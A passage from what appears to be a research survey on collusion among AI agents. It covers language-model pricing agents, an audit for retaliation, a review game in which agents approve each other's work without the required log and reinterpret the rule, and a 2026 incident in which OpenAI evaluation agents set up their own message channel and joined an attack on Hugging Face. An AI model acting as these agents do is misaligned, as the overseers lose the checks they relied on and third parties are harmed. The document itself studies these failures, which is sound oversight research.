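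Here, the private messages clearly show that the agents had a joint plan. But Anthropic does not say whether any agent broke the price floor or how the others reacted, so it is unclear what kept the agents to the plan. Being able to communicate also does not guarantee cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

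### Undercutting without retaliation

The best evidence that concern for future profit keeps these prices high comes from Keppo and colleagues. Patient DeepSeek agents charged 1.80 and short-sighted ones 1.47, as the theory of punishment predicts. But the discount factor was part of the prompt, and a model might simply associate short-sightedness with low prices. GPT-5-mini's short-sighted pairs charged 1.05, far too little to maximise even current-period profit. Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 a vaguer instruction, adding to the sales prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans.

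The agents' responses to undercutting give less support to the idea that they punish rivals. In Lee's markets, Gemini and Claude lowered their prices after about half of new undercuts in the first 30 periods, but after only 22 and 18 per cent in later periods. Many of the later undercuts were only a cent or two, so the figures do not show how the agents would respond to a large one. If three firms charge the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50, for as long as the others do not respond. In the run with visible prices that Bichler and colleagues describe, one agent undercut the other in about a third of the last 100 periods, and the other did not respond. They do not claim that these patterns are equilibria, and they note that a firm may still be able to profit by deviating from a stable high price.

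An agent may also keep its price high because it expects a price cut to start a war, even if its rival would never retaliate. It could have picked up that expectation from its training text. Customers would pay the same high price, but a firm that discovered the mistake could undercut its rival without being punished. The agents' written plans can't settle whether the rival would retaliate, since a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that drive its choices. Forcing one agent to cut its price could settle it, and researchers who train language models to set prices have also tried this test on prompted models.

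## Language models trained by reinforcement learning to set prices

The forced-deviation test is harder to run on language models than on trained Q-learning agents because language models' outputs are partly random, so a rival's price may fall after the forced cut for unrelated reasons. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, dealt with this by running each market twice, once with the cut and once without. They tested prompted models and small models they had trained to set prices. Some of the trained models charged the same high price and earned the same profit but responded quite differently to a rival's price cut, depending on the partner they had trained with.

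### A price cut in a copy of the market

The agents sell in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. At a chosen point, Tran and Yu copy the running market, including the price history and any notes the agents have written. In the copy, they replace one agent's price for a single period, usually with one 10 per cent lower, and let both versions continue. The random seed for each model call is set by the session, agent and period, so the agents make the same random choices in both versions until the changed price appears in what they read.

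Suppose both firms charge 1.81, and the researchers lower firm A's price to 1.63 in the copy. If firm B then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched A's cut, which counts as a response of 1. A response of 0 means that B ignored the cut.

As with the GPT-4 agents, part of B's response to a price cut by A may be ordinary competition. Under the demand formula, B's most profitable price for a single period is about 1.62 when A charges 1.81, and about 1.54 when A charges 1.63. The difference is 0.08, or 43% of A's cut. Tran and Yu calculate this baseline for each test and look for a response that is clearly larger.

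They also check whether the price cut is profitable. In the example, A earns 0.328 before the cut and 0.367 during it. If A then returns to 1.81 while B charges 1.63, A earns 0.229 and loses more than it gained. But if B's price fell by only 0.08, A's later loss would almost exactly cancel its gain. At these prices, A's profit therefore does little to distinguish a rival that punishes from one that follows the baseline, and the size of B's response is better evidence.

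### Checks on the audit

To confirm that the audit detects punishment, Tran and Yu ran it on agents they expected to punish. Q-learning agents trained as in the 2020 experiment lowered their price by 1.3 times the cut, and the cut was unprofitable. However, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that longer deviations against such agents can be profitable. Tran and Yu also told Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with one period at the Nash price. It lowered its price by 1.72 times the cut.

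Other agents served as placebos. Their instructions or training counted only the current period's profit, so they had no reason to punish. Fish and colleagues had looked for punishment in how one GPT-4 agent's price followed the other's during ordinary play. But when Tran and Yu told gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, that future profit did not count, its price followed its rival's about twice as strongly as GPT-4's had, which undermines that kind of evidence. Similar prices do not prove collusion either. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that pairs of DeepSeek agents usually ended up at similar prices, although many runs stayed closer to the Nash price than to the monopoly price.

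Another check is to multiply every amount of money by ten. This changes only the scale, so agents in an equilibrium, collusive or not, should charge ten times as much. A firm that always adds 0.50 to its cost fails this check. With a cost of 1 it charges 1.50, just above the Nash price, but with a cost of 10 it charges 10.50, far below the new Nash price of 14.73.

The audit has a blind spot because each forced cut lasts only one period. It could miss an agent that punishes only repeated cuts.

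### Prompted models: one that retaliates

Of nine prompted models that set prices, only GPT-5.2 responded to a price cut in a way that Tran and Yu classify as punishment. The other models' high prices often depended on the scale of the currency. For example, two copies of Phi-4 scored 0.85 on a price index where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price, but −0.09 when all amounts were ten times larger. Qwen3-32B lowered its price by more than the baseline after a cut, but it responded almost as strongly when instructed that only current profit mattered.

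Given the profit prompt from Fish and colleagues' experiment and a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 fully matched a 10 per cent price cut. Its average response was 1.01, against a baseline of 0.37. When only current profit counted, the response fell to 0.45 and lasted one period. But only two of the eight GPT-5.2 sessions reached cartel-like prices, at about 1.81 and 1.87. In one session, both firms settled far above the monopoly price and earned less than the Nash profit. Profit across the eight sessions averaged 14 per cent above the Nash level, a difference that could be due to chance.

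Tran and Yu went back to the two cartel-like sessions and made six more price cuts in each. The rival matched every one. In the session at 1.81, they also changed only the sentence that stated the model's goal, so that future profit no longer counted. The rival still had a written plan to match cuts, but its average response fell to 0.40, about what a firm maximising current profit would do. This is stronger evidence that a prompted model retaliates for the sake of future profit than the earlier pricing studies offer.

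The evidence that the retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable is weaker. The cuts lost money in both sessions, but they lost about as much after the change of goal, because the agent that made the cut also priced differently afterwards. The comparison uses four cuts from one session, which the researchers chose for its high prices.

The models' written responses were a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses. Some open models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent of theirs but did not retaliate.

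### How the training works

Tran and Yu trained their own models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and the method compares their rewards. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give each answer's advantage as

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / spread of rewards in the group.

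Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. He and colleagues found that this happened in 28 to 45 per cent of training batches on mathematics problems. The method also cannot reward an answer the model never gives, so, as *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) notes, a model can improve only on what it has already sampled. If the model gives an answer once in 2,000 attempts and each group has eight answers, only about one group in 250 will contain it.

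In the pricing experiments, a group consists of eight sessions of 16 periods each. The reward for a price is the profit from that period to the end of the session, with a discount factor of 0.9. It therefore includes the effects of the partner's later responses, without which a model could not learn to punish. In the placebo runs, the discount factor is 0. (The researchers divide by the spread across the whole batch instead of the group.)

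### What three training partners taught

Most runs trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Before training, it charged about 7.40 on average, nearly four times the monopoly price, and earned 13 per cent of the Nash profit.

In self-play, the model learned to add 0.50 to its cost. It did so in all but 2 of the 8,000 prices it set in the audit, kept the same markup when all amounts were ten times larger, and did not respond when a rival cut its price. Because a copy of the model never undercuts systematically, self-play created no incentive for the model to tie its price to its rival's. The result fits Piche and colleagues' finding that ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play made language models greedy.

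The second partner was a scripted tit-for-tat seller, which opened at the monopoly price and then copied the model's last price. A model that gave no weight to the future undercut until it reached the Nash price, but models with a discount factor of 0.9 were deterred by the punishment and learned to keep their price at about the monopoly level. Tit-for-tat never cuts first, so these models gained no experience of responding to a cut and did not learn to punish one. When the researchers paired a trained model with a copy of itself, both charged 2.00, and neither responded when the other undercut.

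The third partner, a scripted cheater, normally charged the monopoly price. From the third period on, it cut that price by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of the periods. The model learned to copy each cut one period later. This did not stop the cuts, but it raised the model's profit because the cheater had often returned to the monopoly price by then. For example, if the cheater cut to 1.64 and then returned to 1.92 just as the model charged 1.64, the model earned about 0.41 instead of 0.34.

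The table shows what happened when the researchers switched learning off and paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The gain is the undercutter's extra profit over nine periods, as a multiple of one period's Nash profit. The last row shows results from the first of nine training runs.

| Training partner | Price | Profit relative to Nash | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
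| Copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

An overseer who looked only at prices and profits could not tell the models trained with tit-for-tat from those trained with the cheater. Comparing each firm's price with its rival's previous price would not help, because both firms charge 2.00 in nearly every period. Only the forced cut shows that undercutting makes money in one market and loses money in the other. When Tran and Yu put one model of each kind in the same market, both again charged 2.00. A price cut lost money against the model trained with the cheater, which matched it, but made money against the model trained with tit-for-tat, which ignored it.

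That mixed pair also serves as a stranger test. Unlike most pairs of Q-learning agents, these models kept their high prices, probably because both had come to charge exactly twice their cost. But this convention depends partly on round numbers. When all amounts were ten times larger, two of the seven cheater-trained models that had held high prices dropped their prices below the Nash price.

### How strong the enforcement is

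Copies of the cheater-trained model enforced their high price in only four of nine training runs, and in two of those the loss from undercutting was small. With so few runs, the true share of runs that produce enforcement could plausibly lie between 14 and 79 per cent.

In three other runs, the copies charged 2.00 and matched a cut in full, but the cut still paid. They passed it back and forth, so that each was the cheaper seller in alternate periods, as the tit-for-tat players in the reviewing example took turns reporting each other. In this market, the undercutter gains 0.395 of a period's Nash profit whenever it is the cheaper seller and loses 0.434 whenever its rival is. If the pattern never ended, the cut would lose money only when

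δ > 0.395/0.434 ≈ 0.91.

At the audit's discount factor of 0.95, the undercutter would lose 0.18 if the exchange continued forever. In the nine-period test, it gains 0.20 because it is the cheaper seller in the last period. The count of four therefore depends partly on the length of the test.

In the remaining two runs, the high price collapsed. In one, the two copies kept undercutting each other until prices fell below cost. In the other, one copy occasionally priced at cost and its rival matched it. In 22 of that run's 40 sessions, both charged that price for most of the second half.

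Where enforcement worked, it deterred only large cuts. In the GRPO runs, cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even though the rival matched them, while cuts of 20 per cent lost money. One reason is that 2.00 is above the monopoly price, so two firms that both drop from 2.00 to 1.80 each lose only about 2 per cent of their profit.

The placebo for these runs, a model trained with the same partner but a discount factor of 0, is also less informative than it looks. To compare models at the same prices, Tran and Yu held both firms at 2.00 for eight periods and then made a cut. The cheater-trained models matched the cut in full, while the placebo responded by only 0.11. But the placebo had started undercutting early in training, and the cheater responds to unprovoked undercutting by charging the Nash price and almost stops cheating. The placebo therefore had little training in matching cuts,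 in addition to giving no weight to future profits.

Fifty further rounds of self-play weakened the enforcement. The copies still charged 2.00 and matched a price cut at once, but prices no longer stayed low afterwards, and a 10 per cent cut became slightly profitable. Training copies of such a model together would not be enough to produce enforcement, but a firm might produce it by accident if it trained its model against a seller with erratic discounts and its competitors then deployed the same model.

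### The price war that no language model found

Tran and Yu had designed the cheater to charge the monopoly price for ten periods if the model answered a cut with a price at least 0.1 below both that cut and the Nash price. Each such price war cost the model 27 per cent of a period's Nash profit but prevented several cuts. Over a session, the model would have earned 5 per cent more by holding the monopoly price and fighting a price war after each cut than by matching the cuts.

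None of the language models learned unaided to answer a price cut with a price war. In each of the nine runs, the model tried a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cut. The obstacle was this rarity, not the delay before a war paid off. A war early in a session would have raised the model's reward by about one period's Nash profit compared with matching the cut, so training would have reinforced it strongly if it had come up more often. Three runs with another training method, PPO, also failed to produce the behavior. PPO compares each answer with a learned estimate instead of a group average, so it can learn even when every answer in a group is the same.

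The model can match a price cut by copying its rival's last price from the prompt, but the prompt does not include the price needed for a price war. When the researchers added a reference price of 1.34 to the prompt, most of the trained models charged exactly that price from the start rather than in response to a cut.

To give the model experience of price wars, the researchers replaced one in ten of its responses to a price cut with a war, and trained the model as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs, the model then began to fight wars unforced, and by the end it did so in 30 to 58 per cent of its responses. In one control, the researchers left the forced wars out of the training update, and the model learned nothing from them. In another, they forced the same low price when the cheater had not cut, and the model learned to charge that price unprovoked.

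The models mostly did not apply what they had learned to other situations. Copies of the four models settled at 2.00, a price the cheater never charged. In three runs, they started a price war only after a cut that came early in a session or from the monopoly price, as in training. Otherwise they matched a 10 per cent cut once, so the cut was profitable. In the fourth run, they also started a price war after cuts from 2.00, and every cut the researchers tried lost money. Being quick to start price wars can also wipe out both sellers' profits. In a run with fewer forced price wars, the copies lowered their prices slightly from 2.00 and ended up in a price war at or below cost in all 40 sessions.

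Q-learning agents did find the price war, because they try every price at random. With three million periods of experience, about 30 times as much as the language models had, 49 of 50 learned to use it in at least a tenth of their responses. With a budget close to the language models', only one in 50 used it at all. The prices an agent can try matter as much as how long it trains. On the grid from the 2020 experiment, whose lowest price is above every price used in the war, the Q-learning agents only matched prices.

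The table counts the runs. A price is high if it is at least halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price when the agent plays a copy of itself.

| Agent and training partner | Runs | Learned the war | High price | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, tit-for-tat | 3 | not applicable | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, cheater | 9 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, cheater, PPO | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Larger Qwen3 models, cheater | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
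| Llama-3.2-1B, cheater | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, cheater, forced wars | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Q-learning, cheater | 50 | 49 | 14 | 10 |

All the trained language models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models firms would probably deploy. Larger models might discover punishments that these did not. Size alone does not seem to be enough, since four Qwen3 models that had not been trained to set prices, with up to 32 billion parameters, fought a price war in only two of their 31,543 responses to the cheater's price cuts. But a large model that reasons before it answers could behave differently after training, and Tran and Yu did not train one. The cheater's rule also made the price war hard to discover, because a price even slightly too high to count as a war did not deter the cheater at all.

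### Habits that look like a cartel in trading

Tran and Yu repeated the audit in a simulated financial market. Each trader learns an asset's value and places an order, and larger orders move the price against the traders. Two traders therefore earn more if both place smaller orders, at the expense of the market maker who sets the price.

In self-play, Qwen3-0.6B learned to set its order equal to the asset value given in its prompt. When others traded heavily, the two traders earned slightly more than a cartel would in theory, although neither reacted when the other ordered more. The model placed the same orders when it traded alone. With half as much outside trading, the same rule made the traders order far more aggressively than they would under competition, and they earned only 30 per cent of the Nash profit.

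Q-learning traders also kept their orders almost as small as a cartel would, without punishing anyone. Early in training, random price movements sometimes made large orders look unprofitable, so the programs stopped trying them. Among language models without instructions to punish, 2 of 140 tests found a significant response to a more aggressive rival, about as many as would be expected by chance.

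Letting the traders exchange messages did not change this. Two copies of Qwen3-8B proposed acting together in about 80 per cent of the messages the researchers analysed, which excluded those that gave the asset's value as zero. The copies made no threats and did not respond to deviations, and on average they lost money.

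## Agents that approve each other's unchecked work

In the pricing experiments, the agents' coordination harmed customers. In a game that Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang published in 2026, coordination harms an overseer who relies on two language-model agents to check each other's work. Each agent must read a full record of how its partner did the work before approving it, but never receives that record. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reused the game and analysed the original runs. It reports that the agents still came to approve each other's work in 93.6 per cent of runs across ten models.

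### A log that never arrives

The two agents, Alice and Bob, play a series of episodes, usually ten. In each episode, each agent does its own task, such as testing whether a short program meets its specification, and saves an answer. It can retrieve a log of every tool call it made. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules require each verdict to rest on the partner's complete log, "with no omission, modification, compression, or summarization".

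Each agent can send one message of up to 200 characters in each of five rounds, or about 1,000 characters in total, but logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters. An agent that follows the rule must therefore reject its partner's work every time.

After the verdicts, each agent learns its reward and whether the two verdicts matched the true quality of the work. It then writes a private note about what happened. Notes, messages and feedback stay in its memory for later episodes. Its instructions are to maximise reward while complying with the rule, but compliance is not part of the reward.

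The 93.6 per cent figure is the share of runs with at least one episode in which both agents accepted, so it doesn't show how often this happened. On ten of the original task sequences, Luo and colleagues found mutual approval in 14 per cent of episodes for Gemma 4 31B, 49 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 85 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The rate was 82 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, which did best on its own tasks.

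### Why approval pays

An agent earns 10 points if its own verdict is right and another 10 if its partner's verdict is right, so both agents always receive the same total. If a reviewer knows only that a piece of work is correct with probability p, its verdict earns an expected 10p points if it accepts and 10(1 − p) if it rejects, so accepting earns more whenever p is above one half. In tests by Luo and colleagues with the open model Qwen3.6-27B, the work was correct about 87 per cent of the time, which made accepting worth an expected 8.7 points and rejecting 1.3. Adding the expected points from the partner's verdict gives an agent's expected total for one episode.

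| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 17.4, 17.4 | 10.0, 10.0 |
| A rejects | 10.0, 10.0 | 2.6, 2.6 |

A gains 7.4 points by accepting, whatever B does. This is true at any discount factor, even if the two never meet again. In the reviewing example, an agent earned more by reporting a silent partner, so only the prospect of retaliation could keep it quiet. Here, mutual acceptance is the only Nash equilibrium of a single episode and needs no threat. An agent that retaliated by rejecting its partner's work would lose 7.4 points, as would the partner.

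As the agents get better at their tasks, a reviewer that rejects everything is wrong more often, so the incentive to break the rule grows. An agent that cares only about reward gains little from reading the log. Even if the log showed for certain whether the work was correct, reading it would raise the expected reward for a verdict only from 8.7 to 10 points. The agent would skip an available log if the effort of reading it outweighed that 1.3-point gain.

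The approvals give the overseer almost no information about whether the work is correct. In the Qwen3.6-27B runs, the agents accepted 145 of 200 pieces of work without the log, and 21 of the 145 were wrong. That 14 per cent error rate is about the same as the 13 per cent rate for all the work, so the agents' short messages to each other did not help them catch mistakes. The agents earn more, the overseer loses the check it asked for, and the rule forbids the approvals, so this is unsanctioned coordination even where the agents never discussed it.

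### How a pair gives in

In one run, an agent followed the rule and rejected its partner's work because the log had not arrived, and it was told its verdict was wrong. The same thing happened the next time it followed the rule. By the fourth episode it had written in its private notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and it accepted the work. This time it was told it was right. Its partner had drawn the same lesson from its own feedback, and from then on the two accepted each other's work.

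Another agent's notes show how it reinterpreted the rule. After its second episode, it wrote that the policy required Bob's complete log, but that it should take this to mean "sufficient evidence". It planned to accept if Bob's answer matched what it found. In the next episode, it accepted on weaker evidence, because "bug" was a valid response for that kind of task and its earlier rejections had received unfavorable feedback. The first reason established only that Bob had answered in the right format.

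No agent in these ten pairs accepted in the first episode. The pairs first reached mutual approval between the second and sixth episodes, and from the eighth onwards all ten approved each other's work every time. On average, an agent first accepted after the feedback had contradicted two of its rejections. Agents wrote a note relaxing the rule after 78 per cent of such contradictions. They accepted in the next episode 72 per cent of the time after writing such a note, and 9 per cent of the time otherwise. In the original runs of Claude Opus 4.6, those last two figures were 97 per cent and zero. This does not prove that writing a note changes the verdict, because the notes may only record a conclusion that the feedback had already prompted.

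In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) examined 45 pairs of agents that had begun approving each other's work without checking it. A language model acting as judge found an explicit agreement to do so in nine pairs. In one, a Gemini agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". The other 36 pairs relaxed the rule on checking work without explicitly agreeing to.

### Whether the agents reciprocate

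If two agents approve each other's work because they are returning favours, each should stop approving a partner that rejects its work. Luo and colleagues came close to testing this when they paired an untrained agent with one they had trained to insist on the log. The trained agent accepted only 8.5 per cent of its partner's work, and the untrained agent could see in the feedback that it was losing points because of these verdicts. A tit-for-tat player would have switched to rejection almost at once, but the untrained agent still accepted 69.0 per cent of the trained agent's work, compared with 72.5 per cent when both agents were untrained.

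Cahyono stopped the reward for five pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents and let them remember only the last two episodes. None of the pairs approved each other's work again, even though both agents in each pair had accepted in the most recent episode. Reciprocity should survive with a memory this short, since tit-for-tat requires remembering only the previous round.

In another pilot with the same model, Bob submitted an answer that the researcher had reversed, admitted that it might be wrong, and added, "I accepted your last one; please accept mine." Agents with a history of mutual approval accepted the wrong work in 2 of 27 cases, and agents without such a history never did. An auditor also asked each agent whether the log had arrived, and its partner would lose 10 points if it truthfully said no. The agents had just accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log, but all 60 answers were truthful.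 The pilots used only one model, and others might be more willing to cover for a partner.

The evidence therefore suggests that the agents respond separately to the same incentive. Each learns from its own feedback that it gains by accepting. The nine pairs with an explicit agreement also had a joint plan, but because each agent already gained by accepting, the agreement needed no threat to enforce it.

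In the Qwen3.6-27B runs, three of the ten pairs approved each other's work, went back to at least one rejection for an episode or two, and then resumed approving. This pattern could mislead an overseer who saw only the verdicts, because it resembles punishment followed by forgiveness but would look the same if an agent had briefly gone back to following the rule.

### Stopping the reward and adding a penalty

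If the reward alone kept mutual approval going, stopping the reward should end it. Cahyono tested this with GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, using program-checking tasks and only two rounds of messages. Each pair played until both agents had accepted in two episodes. Cahyono saved the pair's history at that point, which gave 15 histories for each model, and then resumed each one several times with a different change each time. The whole study has 1,325 runs. The table gives the share of episodes after the change in which both agents accepted without the log.

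| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner for one agent, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New partner for one agent, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
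| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not approve each other's work in any of 450 episodes. So the reward is needed to start mutual approval here, but mostly not to continue it. One DeepSeek agent wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." It apparently no longer treated acceptance as a breach of the protocol. GPT-6-Luna's fall to 56 per cent was inconsistent across histories and could be due to chance.

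These rates may overstate how persistent the behaviour generally is, because Cahyono used only pairs that had started it within ten episodes. The type of task also matters. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories on database searches, telling the agents the reward had stopped cut mutual approval to 1 of 25 episodes.

The penalty took 10 points for each acceptance without the log. With work that is correct 87 per cent of the time, it lowers the value of accepting from 8.7 to −1.3, below the 1.3 from rejecting. But it changes the game in a way its designer might not want. If only the accepting agent pays, two agents that both accept earn 7.4 each, two that both reject earn 2.6 each, and an agent that rejects while its partner accepts earns 10 and leaves the partner with nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a grim trigger could sustain mutual acceptance at any discount factor of at least

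(10 − 7.4)/(10 − 2.6) ≈ 0.35.

A penalty of this size therefore makes retaliation useful when it wasn't before. The penalty would have to exceed 14.8 points to make mutual acceptance worse for the pair than mutual rejection.

Cahyono's agents played only four episodes with the penalty, and the results contain no sign that they threatened each other. They may not have linked the lower reward to the missing log. When an audit message named the violation, mutual approval fell in all 15 GPT-6-Luna histories but mostly continued with the other two models.

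### What an agent takes to a new partner

To replace a partner, Cahyono wiped one agent's memory and left the other's intact. With the reward stopped, mutual approval ended at once because the newcomer always rejected its partner's work. But the experienced agent still accepted 73 per cent of the newcomer's work with GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek and 56 per cent with Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna that its partner was new and remembered nothing made no difference.

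GPT-6-Luna and Gemini accepted the newcomer's work less often than they had accepted their old partners' work. This is unlikely to be retaliation, because the feedback that would have shown them the newcomer's verdicts stopped along with the reward. The newcomer's messages may instead have reminded them of the rule.

Mutual approval returned while the reward was still in place. Within five episodes, both agents had accepted at least twice in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when Cahyono wiped both memories. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs reached this level in every run, whether or not both memories were wiped. Mutual approval still returned in 69 of 90 runs with newcomers from a different model.

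The experienced agent seems to have sped this up mainly because it already accepted its partner's work, so only the newcomer had to learn to do so. GPT-6-Luna newcomers accepted 40 per cent of their partners' work, not clearly more than the 31 per cent among agents in wholly new pairs. Gemini newcomers accepted work clearly more often with an experienced partner than without one, 49 per cent against 22, so the experienced partners may have had some influence on them.

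The pricing agents kept much less when they changed partners, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concluded that their coordination was a convention between the original two. A pricing agent's policy fits the prices that one particular partner charges, whereas a reviewing agent learns something simpler that works with any partner, which is to treat a summary as enough evidence.

The pricing researchers matched two trained agents, whereas Cahyono always matched an experienced agent with a fresh one. A closer equivalent to the pricing test would pair two reviewers that had each learned to accept work while working with other agents. Such reviewers tend to accept work from any partner, so they would probably approve each other's work from the first episode, but nobody has yet tested this.

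Cahyono also tried replacing a partner in a pricing market, with less success. GPT-6-Luna firms charged high prices in all five markets, but prices settled in the range that counted as collusion in only three and stayed above the monopoly level in the other two. Replacing one firm in those three markets usually took prices out of the collusion range, but it did not restore competition, because the new firms had opened above the monopoly price.

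### Which memories keep approval going

With the reward stopped, wiping both agents' memories ended mutual approval in all 45 histories. Cahyono then removed one part at a time from both agents' memories, again with the reward stopped and without telling the agents.

| Removed from memory | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
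| Reasons given with past verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |

The agents' private notes are prominent when mutual approval starts, but deleting only the notes afterwards would change almost nothing. DeepSeek agents could apparently recover the practice from whatever remained. When messages were removed, mutual approval among Gemini agents fell to 22 per cent in pairs that had relaxed the rule separately, but stayed at 96 per cent in the five pairs with an explicit agreement. The agents in those five pairs may have repeated the agreement elsewhere, for example in the reasons for their verdicts.

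With GPT-6-Luna, the habit of approving each other's work depended on remembering rewarded episodes. Five pairs that could remember only the last five episodes approved each other's work in 6 of the first 25 episodes after the reward stopped. They did so in none of the next 25, when they no longer remembered any rewarded episodes. Their more recent, unrewarded approvals did not sustain the habit. Pairs that remembered all episodes approved each other's work in 18 of 25 episodes in both periods.

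In social dilemmas, however, more memory often reduces cooperation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven language models play four social dilemma games for up to 500 rounds, and found that longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 per cent of the time when it could see two past rounds and 20.6 per cent when it could see 80. Old defections and the retaliation that followed stayed in view, which made trust harder to rebuild. When the researchers replaced the visible history with an equally long, invented record of cooperation, cooperation largely recovered.

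The content of the memory seems to matter more than its length. In the review game, the record is full of evidence that accepting is beneficial, whereas a long prisoner's dilemma leaves a record of defections. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found a related effect in simulated stock trading, where models that otherwise kept to their goal often drifted from it after reading the record of a weaker agent that had drifted.

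### How much the game resembles real review

No competent manager would knowingly require a reviewer to read a log that the message limit makes impossible to send. Cahyono calls accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation to such a rule, and objects mainly to agents that keep doing so after the reward has stopped. To test agents when the rule could be followed, Cahyono lifted the message limit and made Bob's work faulty. The experienced agents wrongly accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, both with Gemini, which also shows that they had not simply fallen into the habit of accepting everything.

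But a script delivered the logs in the experiment, so it tested whether agents use evidence they are given, not whether they would insist on getting it. In runs by Luo and colleagues where the log could be sent from the start, Qwen3.6-27B agents received a complete copy only half the time. In the 100 cases where they did not receive one, they accepted the work 95 times. A looser check that ignored formatting differences counted more logs as complete, but agents still accepted 95 per cent of the work that lacked one. The impossible rule is therefore not the whole cause. Agents may approve unchecked work even when they can follow the rule, if following it earns them nothing.

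Agents in the game must also either accept or reject, while a real reviewer could tell someone that the procedure doesn't work. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave coding agents an impossible task and let them stop, refuse or ask a person for help. The agents edited a forbidden test file in only 3 of 202 episodes, each time after a forged message had given them permission. This suggests that having these other options helps, but these agents also hadn't received repeated feedback that obedience was a mistake.

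Being able to stop and report back does not always keep agents from breaking a rule. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave 12 open models that option in office tasks they could finish only by breaking a rule. The agents had no partner to protect. When the rule was in an internal document, they broke it in 32.2 per cent of runs, and in 43.6 per cent when the software kept urging them to finish. In nearly all the violations with urging, the rule had already appeared on the agent's screen. When the user stated the rule directly, as in the review game, violations fell to 4.7 per cent without urging and 8.5 per cent with it, which fits the review agents' good behaviour in their first episode.

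Agents already review each other's work outside the laboratory. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined code changes that agents had submitted to popular software projects. About 61 per cent received no recorded review, and agents wrote 72 per cent of the comments on the rest. Reviewers on these projects can usually read the code, which gives them more information than a 200-character message would.

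The pressure to approve is realistic, though. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where AI tools helped to double the number of code changes per developer. Each human reviewer's load also doubled, and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. When most work is sound, a reviewer who skips the check rarely sees any harm from it, and the review agents learn the same thing from their feedback.

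An overseer may also be unable to tell who checked the work. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a financial software start-up that required someone other than the author to approve each change. In 71 of 263 cases, the only approval came from an AI agent using the technical lead's account. The company intended this workflow, and the agent ran its own review first, so this is not a case of collusion. But the platform recorded each approval as the lead's, and neither the platform nor the lead recorded which decisions the lead had actually made, so an approval that no one had thought about would have looked the same.

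## Coordination among OpenAI's agents in 2026

The reviewing agents could write to each other only because the game allowed it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart set up their own communication channel, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full hacking ability. Tens of thousands of agents worked in parallel, each on its own task. On 8 July, some began leaving messages for each other on a shared internal service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on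 the main message board by 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

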